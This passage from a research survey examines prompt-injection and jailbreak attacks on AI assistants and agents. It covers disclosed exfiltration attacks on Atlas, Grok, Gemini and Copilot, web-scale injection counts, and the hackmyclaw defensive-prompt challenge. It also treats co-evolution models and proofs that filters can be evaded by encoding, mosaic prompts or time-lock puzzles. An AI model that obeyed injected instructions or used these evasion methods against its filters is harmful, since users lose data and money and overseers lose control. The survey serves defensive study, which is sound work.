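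Ordinary users' jailbreak attempts may not have become more elaborate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the complexity of messages in large collections of real conversations stayed roughly constant over time, while the assistants' replies became less toxic. Messages from specialized jailbreak communities also differed little in complexity from those on general platforms. These results are not directly comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, who measured only the length of prompts that people thought worth sharing.

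### The Atlas patch cycle

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who listed its defenses but called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a round of attack and repair that had taken place entirely inside the company:

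1. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacker could test each injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.
2. The attacker found what OpenAI calls a new class of injections, including strategies that had not appeared in its tests with human attackers or in outside reports.
3. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.
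4. It then gave the new version to all Atlas users.

In the published example, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI does not define the new class, so it may be only a new technique under PIAtlas's stricter definitions. The company also gives no success rates before or after the repair.

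OpenAI says that such discoveries can also lead it to change the safety instructions in the model's context, which are a prompt-level defense. These instructions are one of several layers in Atlas that the company can revise, and OpenAI does not separate the layers' effects in its account.

OpenAI expected attackers to keep adapting and wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, took the same view of Google's office software. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering rather than simple commands to override instructions. By July, OpenAI had built GPT-Red, a far larger automated attacker. None of these accounts describes a later attack that got past the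 December repair.

Another ChatGPT vulnerability went through a full cycle of attack and defense. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that sent private data to the attacker's server by making the agent add the data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by forbidding the agent to build or extend addresses. The security company Radware then found a variant, ZombieAgent, that gave the agent a set of complete addresses it could use to spell out the data one character at a time. OpenAI then barred the agent from opening links in emails unless the links were in a well-known public index or the user had provided them.

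The first repair blocked one way of sending data out, but the attack variant still got data out without breaking the new rule. The second repair covers more cases but makes the agent less useful, since it can no longer follow many legitimate links.

### The disclosures of August 2026

Two security companies published attacks on three widely used assistants in the same week of August 2026. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) covers xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) covers Microsoft's Copilot Personal.

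| Assistant | What the attack obtained | When the maker was told | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | The user's name, rough location, subscription level and messages in the conversation | June 3, 2026 | Still worked on August 19 |
| Gemini | Forbidden content and the system instructions | Adversa AI did not report it | Worked much less often than in June |
| Copilot Personal | Data from connected email, file and calendar accounts, and lasting changes to the assistant's memory | December 2025 | Microsoft released a fix on August 18 |

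Some press reports named the wrong Microsoft product. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) refer to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Varonis names the consumer version, and the United Nations University (UNU) states that this attack did not affect the business version. A related flaw, SearchLeak, did affect the business version. The Next Web reported that one click on a Microsoft link could have exposed a business user's emails, calendar and files, and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical in June.

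The makers responded differently. Microsoft took about eight months to repair Copilot Personal. xAI acknowledged Adversa AI's report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two further messages in August. Adversa AI did not report the Gemini attack to Google because its vulnerability reporting program excludes jailbreaks. The attack became less effective anyway, and Adversa AI could not tell whether a new filter, a new model or both were responsible.

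The attack on Grok began when a user asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted with its own code-running tool and then followed. A filter that checked only the page could not have detected their content. Adversa AI argues that Grok also trusted the decrypted text more because it came from code Grok had just run. That would fit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, but Adversa AI reports no test of the same instructions in plain text, so we don't know how much the encryption helped.

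The 2026 attack is best described as a new combination of mostly known techniques, delivered through a channel that filters did not cover. Adversa AI notes that researchers had already hidden requests in simpler codes, and that Johann Rehberger had demonstrated data theft through code-running tools since 2023. Grok had also leaked chat messages before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a leak caused by a malicious image. xAI closed the report without a fix because it saw no practical impact.

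The Copilot attack relied partly on a conventional software flaw, which let a specially made link open Copilot with the attacker's prompt already entered and run it before the user pressed a key. A system prompt that tells the model to take its goals only from the user would give little protection here, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. The lasting changes to memory came from an ordinary indirect injection in a web page that Copilot summarized.

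Varonis had found two other Copilot flaws that year, including SearchLeak, and all three could be exploited with a single click on a link that looked legitimate. The researchers discovered the latest flaw in an unusual way, by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. Its explanations revealed the setting that allowed prompts to do so.

### Injections on the open web

Researchers can also search public web pages directly for injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After removing tutorials, news reports and other harmless matches, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that scan internet servers brought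 the total to 15,387.

Few of these injections resembled the thefts in the August disclosures. More than half were meant to spoil the AI system's output, for example by having it produce random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, website or job applicant. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. Some injections had more than one purpose.

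Site operators placed 78% of the injections, often in technical data that browsers don't display. Many of these operators see the injections as a defense against intruding AI systems.

The injections were also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of cases. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so the number of pages is a poor measure of how many people write injections.

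Almost all the injections (99%) told the model to abandon its current task, but most of the search phrases came from known attacks of this kind, so the method was bound to find them. An injection that presented its request as a necessary step in the user's task, like those that beat Spotlighting, could easily contain none of the phrases. The search would also miss many injections in other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show the malicious text only to AI agents.

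Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Many site operators evidently leave the same text in place while models change. The figure doesn't measure how long a typical injection lasts, because the team looked only at pages that still had one in October 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarize the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some low rates for other formats are misleading because long pages exceeded certain models' limits, and those models gave no usable summary. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

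Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Most of the attempts were simple, and Google found little use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

Some malicious injections are in circulation. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples on live websites meant to commit financial fraud, delete data or steal access keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one designed to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. These cases don't show how many such attacks succeed.

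### Attacks and repairs that nobody reports

A successful theft may leave little trace. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the Copilot flaw, but it explained that stolen data would leave in a request that looked like Copilot's normal web traffic. Changes to Copilot's memory appeared only on a settings page that few users open, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

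Companies also fix weaknesses without announcing it, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-3.5 in November 2023 and Google may have done with Gemini in 2026. When an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company trained the model to resist it, added a filter or changed the system prompt, so product histories are poor evidence of how long any one kind of defense lasts.

Disclosures also leave out most failed attacks. A security company has good reason to publish an attack that worked, especially if it sells protection, as Adversa AI and Varonis do, but less reason to report weeks of failed attempts on another product. If the number of attempts is unknown, ten disclosures in a year could come from a weak product or from a strong one that thousands of people had tested.

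### The hackmyclaw challenge

One public challenge counted the failed attacks on a working email assistant, which was built on Claude Opus 4.6 and withstood 6,000 attempts. Irarrázaval described the setup in February 2026 in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on the agent software OpenClaw and could read a file of secrets. Irarrázaval invited the public at hackmyclaw.com to extract the secrets by email.

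The defensive prompt, about 15 lines long, told Fiu never to reveal the file, and never to disclose credentials, run code, change its own files or send data elsewhere because of an email. People sent fake emergencies, compliance audits and support tickets, in several languages. After three days, Fiu had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. Willison reported that about 2,000 people had tried by June, and nobody had obtained the secret.

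The hackmyclaw result is the main evidence from the field that a short prompt can withstand attacks, and it contrasts with the contests in which attackers broke every defense. But the average participant made only three attempts, far fewer than the teams that beat a single filter in LLMail-Inject needed on average. Participants also got little feedback, because the prompt told Fiu not to answer emails without permission, as Irarrázaval explained in the Hacker News (2026) discussion.

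The number of attacks probably made Fiu more likely to treat emails as malicious. After a few hundred emails, it began to skip messages as likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Seeing earlier attempts had also helped defenders in the AgentBeats tests. An ordinary assistant might receive one malicious email among hundreds of harmless ones, with no earlier attacks to warn it.

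Even without these complications, the result could not show whether the prompt or the model protected the secret, because every email went to the same model with the same kind of prompt. Irarrázaval credits both, concluding that 15 lines of prompt were enough but also that the strength of Opus 4.6 was probably why nobody succeeded.

Separating them requires a control that uses the same model and emails but omits the defensive rules. The control prompt should still say that the file is confidential, since Fiu might otherwise share the contents just to be helpful. In both versions, each email should go to a fresh copy of the assistant so that earlier attacks don't affect the result. The experiment would be affordable, since the challenge published its attack log and the original 6,000 attempts cost about $500 in model use.

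Suppose the control leaked the secret five times and the version with the rules never did. If the rules made no difference and the emails were independent, each leak would be equally likely in either version. The chance that all five would occur in the control would then be (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so this result would be fairly good evidence that the rules helped.

If the control never leaked either, the model alone would have been enough to stop these emails. The rules might still help against stronger attacks, but these emails would be too weak to show it. Repeating the comparison with weaker models, which Irarrázaval also wants to test, would make any difference easier to detect. Reflection AI's test of its policy included such a control, but only against one fixed injection. Testing whether the rules keep working would require attackers who can keep revising their emails against the model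 with and without the rules.

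## Models of co-evolution and how well they fit the data

Biologists have long studied how parasites and hosts change in response to each other, and their models predict what a contest between attackers and defenders should look like. The models apply to prompts only by analogy, because prompts don't breed or inherit anything. But they suggest tests that could be run on the records of prompt contests, and a few researchers have come close to running them.

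### The Red Queen and the arms race

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that old groups of species in the fossil record seemed just as likely to die out as young ones, although they had had much longer to adapt. He explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes it, each improvement in a species is cancelled by counter-adaptations in other species. A species must therefore keep changing to survive, yet its average fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing) stays the same. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

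Other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but the pattern has a useful counterpart in prompts. Suppose an unbroken defensive prompt has a 10% chance of failing in any given week, however long it has lasted. More than half of such prompts would fail within seven weeks, and a prompt that had survived for a year would be no safer than a new one. Tensor Trust's records could show whether defenses behave this way, though no published analysis seems to report this. An analyst would have to account for the weakest defenses failing first, which could make defenses seem to become safer with age even if no individual defense did.

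Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described how an adaptation in one lineage can provoke a counter-adaptation in another and lead to runaway escalation. In their account, one side may drive the other to extinction, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the race may cycle forever. An arms race can therefore stop, whereas Red Queen dynamics require both sides to keep changing.

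Dawkins and Krebs also discussed the life-dinner principle, which holds that prey should be under more pressure to improve than predators, because prey that lose a chase die while the predator only misses a meal. Similarly, an attacker whose injection fails has wasted one email, but the victim may lose a mailbox if it succeeds. However, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, found in mathematical models that the side with more to lose doesn't always come out ahead. They contrasted the life-dinner principle with the rare-enemy principle, under which prey adapt slowly to a predator they seldom meet. Many developers may be in that position, since they have much to lose but rarely see a real attack.

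### Escalation and fluctuation

Biologists distinguish two main patterns of co-evolution. In escalation, each side builds on its earlier gains, so later attackers beat earlier defenders and later defenders stop earlier attacks. In fluctuation, defenders adapt to the attacks that are common at the time and lose their resistance to older ones, which can then return.

Biologists use the term "Red Queen" inconsistently. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, use it only for fluctuation, as many biologists do. Brockhurst and colleagues use it for both patterns and add a third, the chase. In a chase, defenders keep moving away from attackers by changing in any of many possible directions, and attackers follow.

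Which pattern appears can depend on how much resistance harms the host in other ways. In one laboratory experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, bacteria and a virus escalated for a long time and then began to fluctuate, because the accumulated harm had made it harder for the bacteria to add more resistance. In soil, where resistance does more harm to the bacteria, the same species fluctuated from the start.

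A prompt also has limited room for defenses. A Tensor Trust player who had run out of space could ban a new trick only by deleting something else, which might let an old attack back in. A company that trains a model can keep old attacks in its training data, so we should expect more escalation in training than in prompts. But training can involve trade-offs too, as it did when early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 got better with tool results but worse with pasted text.

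Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew bacteria and viruses together in soil and found that mixing the populations shifted their coevolution from fluctuation to escalation. They had expected this because mixing exposes the bacteria to more viruses, which favors broad resistance. If the analogy holds, contests that give many developers the same large collection of attacks should have a similar effect.

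Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used software to test the effect of remembering old opponents. They had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Programs evolved against a single opponent could together defeat or match 283 of 294 programs written by people, but each one alone defeated only about 28%. The researchers then required each new program to beat all of its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs became effective against a wider range of opponents, and programs from separate runs behaved more alike.

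The Core War result gives some support to the idea that defenders who face the same long history of attacks will converge. But Core War programs both attack and defend under fixed rules, whereas a system prompt only defends, and the model it is used with may change within a month.

### The time-shift test

A steady attack success rate (ASR) can mean that neither side is changing or that both are changing equally fast. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that biologists face the same ambiguity when they test only hosts and parasites from the same date. They resolve it with a time-shift experiment, which holds one side fixed and tests it against the other side's past, present and future forms. Microbes suit this method because many survive freezing.

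Suppose we take a prompt written in May and attack it with texts from January, May and September, all on the same model. The rates below are invented, but they follow the two patterns that *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* gives for such tests.

| Attacks used on the May prompt | ASR under escalation | ASR under fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| From January | 20% | 20% |
| From May | 40% | 40% |
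| From September | 60% | 20% |

Under fluctuation, attackers in September have adapted to newer prompts and dropped the tricks that worked in May. A study of viruses from horse chestnut leaves found a similar pattern. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, the viruses were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and tended to do worse on bacteria from four months earlier.

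The test has to cover a long enough period. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns that fluctuation can look like escalation over a short period, because both sides escalate during parts of a cycle. A contest lasting a few weeks might cover only one of those parts.

### How close anyone has come to running one

Nobody seems to have published a full time-shift test of Tensor Trust, although the data would allow one. The records have dates and player numbers, cover eight months of attacks, and include nearly 54,000 defenses that players used. A researcher could take attacks and defenses from several months and run every attack against every defense. The main difficulty would be getting access to the 2023 models that the game used, or to substitutes that respond similarly. Most accounts used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but some used Claude Instant or Google's PaLM 2.

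The closest study, *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), reanalyzed all 563,349 attack records. It grouped attacks with similar wording into families. When an owner changed the defense after a family first broke the account, the study compared the family's success rate against that account before and after the change. It also tracked the family's success against other players over the same periods, to check whether the family had become less effective everywhere.

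In the 203 cases with enough data, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the revised accounts than against other players (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). The difference was 47.4 points when counting only the exact text that had broken the account, and 16.5 points with a looser definition of a family. Players' repairs therefore seem to have protected them best against the attack they had just seen and less well against variations of it.

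This is good evidence that defenders adapted, but it can't show whether the game escalated or fluctuated. The comparison ended a week after each break-in, too soon to see whether players later dropped the new protection. Players also chose when to revise, and attackers chose whether to return. Chen and colleagues suggest testing revised defenses against a fixed set of attacks.

When companies replay old attacks on a new model, they run half of a time-shift test. GPT-Red's success against OpenAI's earlier models resembles the other half, in which new attacks are tried on old models. Both results are consistent with escalation. But people wrote the old attacks, while a program with an enormous training budget produced the new ones, so the attackers' progress may be due more to spending than to adaptation to better defenses.

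*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which populations of attacks and defenses take turns evolving and researchers score each attack and defense against many opponents. This would measure how much harder a defense makes attacks once attackers have adapted to it, and how many harmless requests defenders end up refusing in order to stop an attack. The paper points out that most current tests cover only a fixed set of attacks on a fixed model.

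### What the transfer matrix resembles

The transfer matrix from the first IPI Arena also resembles escalation, because attacks that worked on strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but seldom the reverse. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* explains that arms races between bacteria and viruses produce nested ranges, in which a more advanced virus can infect all the bacteria its predecessors could, plus others. But the matrix compares models that were available at the same time, so their differences may come from how much each company spent on safety training rather than from co-evolution.

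Råberg and colleagues show how to get more information from such a matrix. They exposed nine strains of a toxic alga to ten strains of a parasite. Of the 90 combinations, 70 always led to infection, five never did and 15 sometimes did. The algae's growth depended on the particular pairing, and the team calculated why. In a purely nested system, the gap between strong and weak hosts varies from parasite to parasite, but the hosts' ranking stays the same. Here, about three quarters of the effect came from changes in the ranking, with one alga doing better than another against one parasite but worse against a different one. Such reversals make fluctuation possible, because no host is best against every parasite.

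The same calculation on the transfer matrix would show how much models differ in overall strength and in their particular weaknesses. There are signs of both. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, forged reasoning had the highest success rate overall and was among the three best strategies against GPT models, Claude models and open models. Fake syntax and delimiters were also among the three best against GPT and Claude, but open models were more susceptible to other strategies. These rankings are rough because a few contestants who used one strategy many times could change its success rate.

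Some old attack methods can also recover after revision. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes a program that revised 47 published jailbreak methods against recent models. The revisions improved 44 of them and raised the average ASR from 18.8% to 47.3%. This looks more like a chase than fluctuation, since the attacks had to change before they worked better. Under fluctuation, an old text would succeed again without revision because defenders had stopped guarding against it.

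### A finite stock or a constant yield

Whether attackers will eventually run out of new attacks is a separate question, and two simple models give opposite answers. In the finite-stock model, a system has *N* weaknesses, and each attempt has a small probability λ of finding any particular one. The probability that a weakness is still undiscovered after *n* attempts is (1 − λ)^*n*, or approximately e^(−λ*n*). The expected number of weaknesses found is therefore

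*N*(1 − e^(−λ*n*)).

With 50 weaknesses and λ = 0.001, attackers would find about 5 in the first 100 attempts, 32 in the first 1,000 and nearly all 50 by the 5,000th. In the constant-yield model, each attempt finds a new weakness with the same probability *c*, however many are already known, so the expected total after *n* attempts is *cn*. With *c* = 0.05, attackers would also find 5 in the first 100 attempts, but 50 in the first 1,000 and 250 in the first 5,000. The models can't be distinguished in a short contest because their curves start out almost the same.

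A plateau in discoveries can also be misleading. Suppose half of the 50 weaknesses are a hundred times harder to find, with λ = 0.00001. After 5,000 attempts, attackers would have found about 26, nearly all of them easy to find, and the next 5,000 attempts would add only one or two. The system would look almost fully explored even though nearly half of its weaknesses were still unknown.

The nearly straight lines from the IPI Arena are weaker evidence for a constant yield than they seem, because they plot successful attacks rather than weaknesses. Suppose a model has a single weakness, which an attacker finds on the hundredth attempt and then exploits in one scenario after another. If the attack works 10% of the time, every further 1,000 attempts produce about 100 successes, so the line keeps rising although the attacker has nothing left to discover. Gray Swan's removal of duplicates wouldn't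 flatten it, because the same text counts again in every new scenario and against every new model.

Reuse on this scale is realistic. In 8.9% of the Tensor Trust attacks that Chen and colleagues traced, the attacker had received the same text from another player before first using it. These attacks accounted for 23.2% of successful hijacks. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks whose text the attacker was the first to use.

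Automated attackers also tend to repeat what works. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a model to write jailbreaks and rewarded it only for success. After 12 training updates against a defender that never changed, the variety of its attacks on each request had fallen to about half its original level. Against a defender that was also learning, variety had fallen only to 89%. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so staying close to past successes earned the attacker more reward. Tava ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference between the two defenders is uncertain.

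Which model fits better depends on what we count. Tensor Trust's records contain 271,378 different attack texts, ignoring minor differences in spacing and capitalization. Chen and colleagues sorted these into 121,226 families, or 98,695 with a looser measure of similarity. There are fewer techniques than families. When an assistant compared 30 pairs of texts that only the looser measure had put in the same family, 73% of the pairs used the same technique. The coarsest grouping is the six classes in PIAtlas, all of which were in use by 2023.

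So far, rewording attacks seems to give a constant yield, while technique classes look like a finite stock. The evidence on individual techniques is less clear. Plotting distinct techniques against attempts on one unchanged model would help more than another plot of successes. The result would apply only to that model, because new abilities can add to the stock. For example, when models began to write out their reasoning, attackers learned to forge it.

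### A game in which the defender commits first

A developer has to deploy a prompt before attackers can study it, which game theorists call commitment. To see how this affects the defender, suppose the developer has two prompts. Prompt A warns mainly about forged messages, and prompt B mainly about false prerequisites, in which the attacker presents their task as a step the user's task requires. The table gives each attack's chance of success.

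| | Forged message | False prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An attacker who knows which prompt is in use will choose the attack that works better against it, scoring 0.6 against prompt A and 0.5 against prompt B. Prompt B is therefore the best fixed choice.

The developer can do better by choosing a prompt at random for each request. If the software uses prompt A with probability *p*, a forged message succeeds with probability

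0.1*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.4*p*,

and a false prerequisite succeeds with probability

0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p*.

At *p* = 0.375, both attacks succeed with probability 0.35. At any other value, one attack does better than this, and the attacker will choose it. Using prompt A 37.5% of the time therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.35, even if the attacker has read both prompts and knows how often each appears. This works only if the attacker doesn't know which prompt the software has picked this time.

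This protection weakens quickly with repeated attempts. With a new random choice each time, an attacker has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

Now suppose an attacker invents a fictional setting that succeeds with probability 0.7 against either prompt. Randomizing no longer helps, because the attack succeeds with probability 0.7 against every mixture of the two. But an attack that succeeded with probability 0.4 against prompt A and 0.3 against prompt B would succeed with probability about 0.34 against the mixture, so the attacker would gain nothing by using it. The 0.35 success rate holds only as long as nobody finds an attack that does better against the mixture.

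The developer can respond to the fictional setting with a third prompt, C, that concedes 0.2 to that attack but 0.4 to each of the older ones. The best mixture now concedes 0.38, using prompt C about 64% of the time and dividing the rest between A and B in the old proportions. The developer has done more work and is still slightly worse off than before the new attack, a small example of the Red Queen effect. Kumar and colleagues describe a training method, Policy Space Response Oracles, that repeats these steps, adding a strong reply to the current mixture of strategies and then solving the enlarged game.

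Randomizing helps when prompts have different weaknesses, but it may help less with real prompts than in this example. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues beat both Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching almost every time, so switching between those two at random would probably have achieved little.

### Where the analogy fails

Unlike natural selection, developers can prepare for attacks that don't exist yet. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues expect each more resistant model to help them train a stronger attacker. A developer that controls both sides can run many rounds of co-evolution before real attackers take part.

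Knowledge also spreads differently in Tensor Trust than between hosts and parasites. A host that survives an infection doesn't gain the parasite's ability to infect others, but a player who lost money could read the attack and use it both to attack others and to improve their own defense. Chen and colleagues found that, within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Four fifths of the reuse in the first two weeks came on the first day. Among owners who returned to the game within a week of a break-in, 78% had changed their defense by then and 45% had used the attack on someone else.

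Model replacement has no close parallel in the biological experiments. When a company switches its product to a new model, every copy changes at once, and an attack may stop working everywhere on the same day. A defensive prompt that worked for months may also fail, because its author tested the wording on the old model. The Red Queen hypothesis holds that species evolve mainly in response to other species, and much less in response to the physical environment. For a prompt, a new model is like a sudden change of climate, and it may matter more than what attackers do.

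Finally, defenders can change the contest by no longer relying on the model to protect itself. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses of models that held secrets. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. Contestants at SaTML 2024 got past similar filters by having the model describe the secret, so this defense may not stop every attacker. A developer can also keep the secret out of the prompt altogether, so that no wording can extract it.

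## Mathematical limits and defenses outside the prompt

Experiments can show that a particular defense has failed or has held so far. Showing that every defense of a given kind must fail requires a proof. Researchers have published several such proofs since 2023. Each rests on assumptions about the model, the attacker or the defense, and those assumptions determine whether the proof applies to a defense written in the prompt.

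### Behavior that a long enough prompt brings out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. If the ill-behaved source has weight α, the model's probability distribution is

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the style of whichever source was more likely to have produced it. After a prompt *s*, the odds in favor of the ill-behaved source are

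(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)).

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some amount β on average. They also assume that P₋ scores at most γ, a negative number on a scale of behavior from −1 to 1, whatever the prompt. They then prove that for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model scores below γ + ε. With α = 10⁻⁸, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, which fit the team's estimates for Llama models, about five sentences are enough. If training made the behavior another hundred million times rarer, about nine would be enough.

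In this account, a defensive prompt is text typical of P₊. It lowers the odds, so the attacker has to add more text to raise them again. Under some further assumptions, the attack length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the length of the defensive prompt. The team's estimates imply that the attacker needs two or three extra sentences for each sentence of defense. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, a default safety prompt delayed the change in behavior by only about one sentence.

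The proof covers only models that fit this description, and nobody has shown that current ones do. It requires the ill-behaved source to stay bad after every possible instruction, and the team had to train a second model to stand in for that source. If training removed a behavior completely, α would be zero and the proof would not apply. The attack also consists of several sentences of open misbehavior, which a filter might detect. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could help, but an assistant that has to read long emails can't use a strict limit.

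### Forbidden answers made from permitted parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that allow or forbid a model's replies based on their meaning. Suppose a user makes a codebook that pairs forbidden replies with allowed ones. If the model will apply any codebook the user describes, every allowed reply could be a forbidden one in code. A filter that has access only to the reply, and not to the user's codebooks, must therefore allow every reply or none.

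Their other main argument is based on an attack that doesn't need a code, which they call a mosaic prompt. The user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and then combines them, for example into a malicious program whose functions are each harmless on their own. In the extreme case, a filter allows only two replies. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for the forbidden answer one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. A program could easily hold that many, but the provider could notice them.

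The codebook proof does not directly cover a rule in the system prompt. The filter receives only the encoded reply, but the model has access to the plain content while encoding it and could refuse. Models often don't refuse, as contestants at SaTML 2024 showed when they got around filters by having the model describe the secret one character at a time.

Mosaic prompts are a more basic problem for a defensive prompt, because no single conversation has to contain anything that breaks the rule. Better wording can't supply the context from the other conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and monitoring of users instead. Their argument has limits, since the user must already know how the parts fit together. It is also less relevant to indirect injection, where the attacker usually wants one forbidden action, such as a payment, that can't be carried out in pieces.

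### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can use this difference to get past the filter with time-lock puzzles, cryptographic messages that are quick to create but take a long computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs significantly faster can't open it or even tell that the prompt contains one.

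Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model has a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe. But they designed the model in the proof to find and open the puzzles, and they accept that its behavior is contrived. The proof does not show that attackers can get harmful prompts past a filter this way for any model on sale.

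The attack on Grok in August 2026 was a milder version of the same idea, since Grok decrypted instructions that a filter checking only the page could not read. The page presumably contained everything needed for decryption, so a filter that could run code could have decrypted the instructions too. A time-lock puzzle would defeat even that filter unless it could spend as much time as the model.

The proof does not apply to prompt-level defenses, because a model following a rule in its prompt can use all of its own computing power to apply it. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model, and defenders try to put it there when they write a defensive prompt. The proof does not cover how well the model then judges.

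### Two situations that look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the argument that applies most directly to agents. Suppose an agent receives an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, in which case the agent should pay, or an attacker may have written the same email. If the agent can't check the claim, it observes the same thing in both situations, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both.

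The agent then pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. If the agent always makes the same decision, one is 100%. No wording, training or filter can change this, because the proof covers every way of deciding from the same observations.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the result applies only to deployments that contain such a pair of situations. A reliable check can remove such a pair. For example, if the agent can look up approvals in the department's own records, the two emails no longer lead to the same observations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

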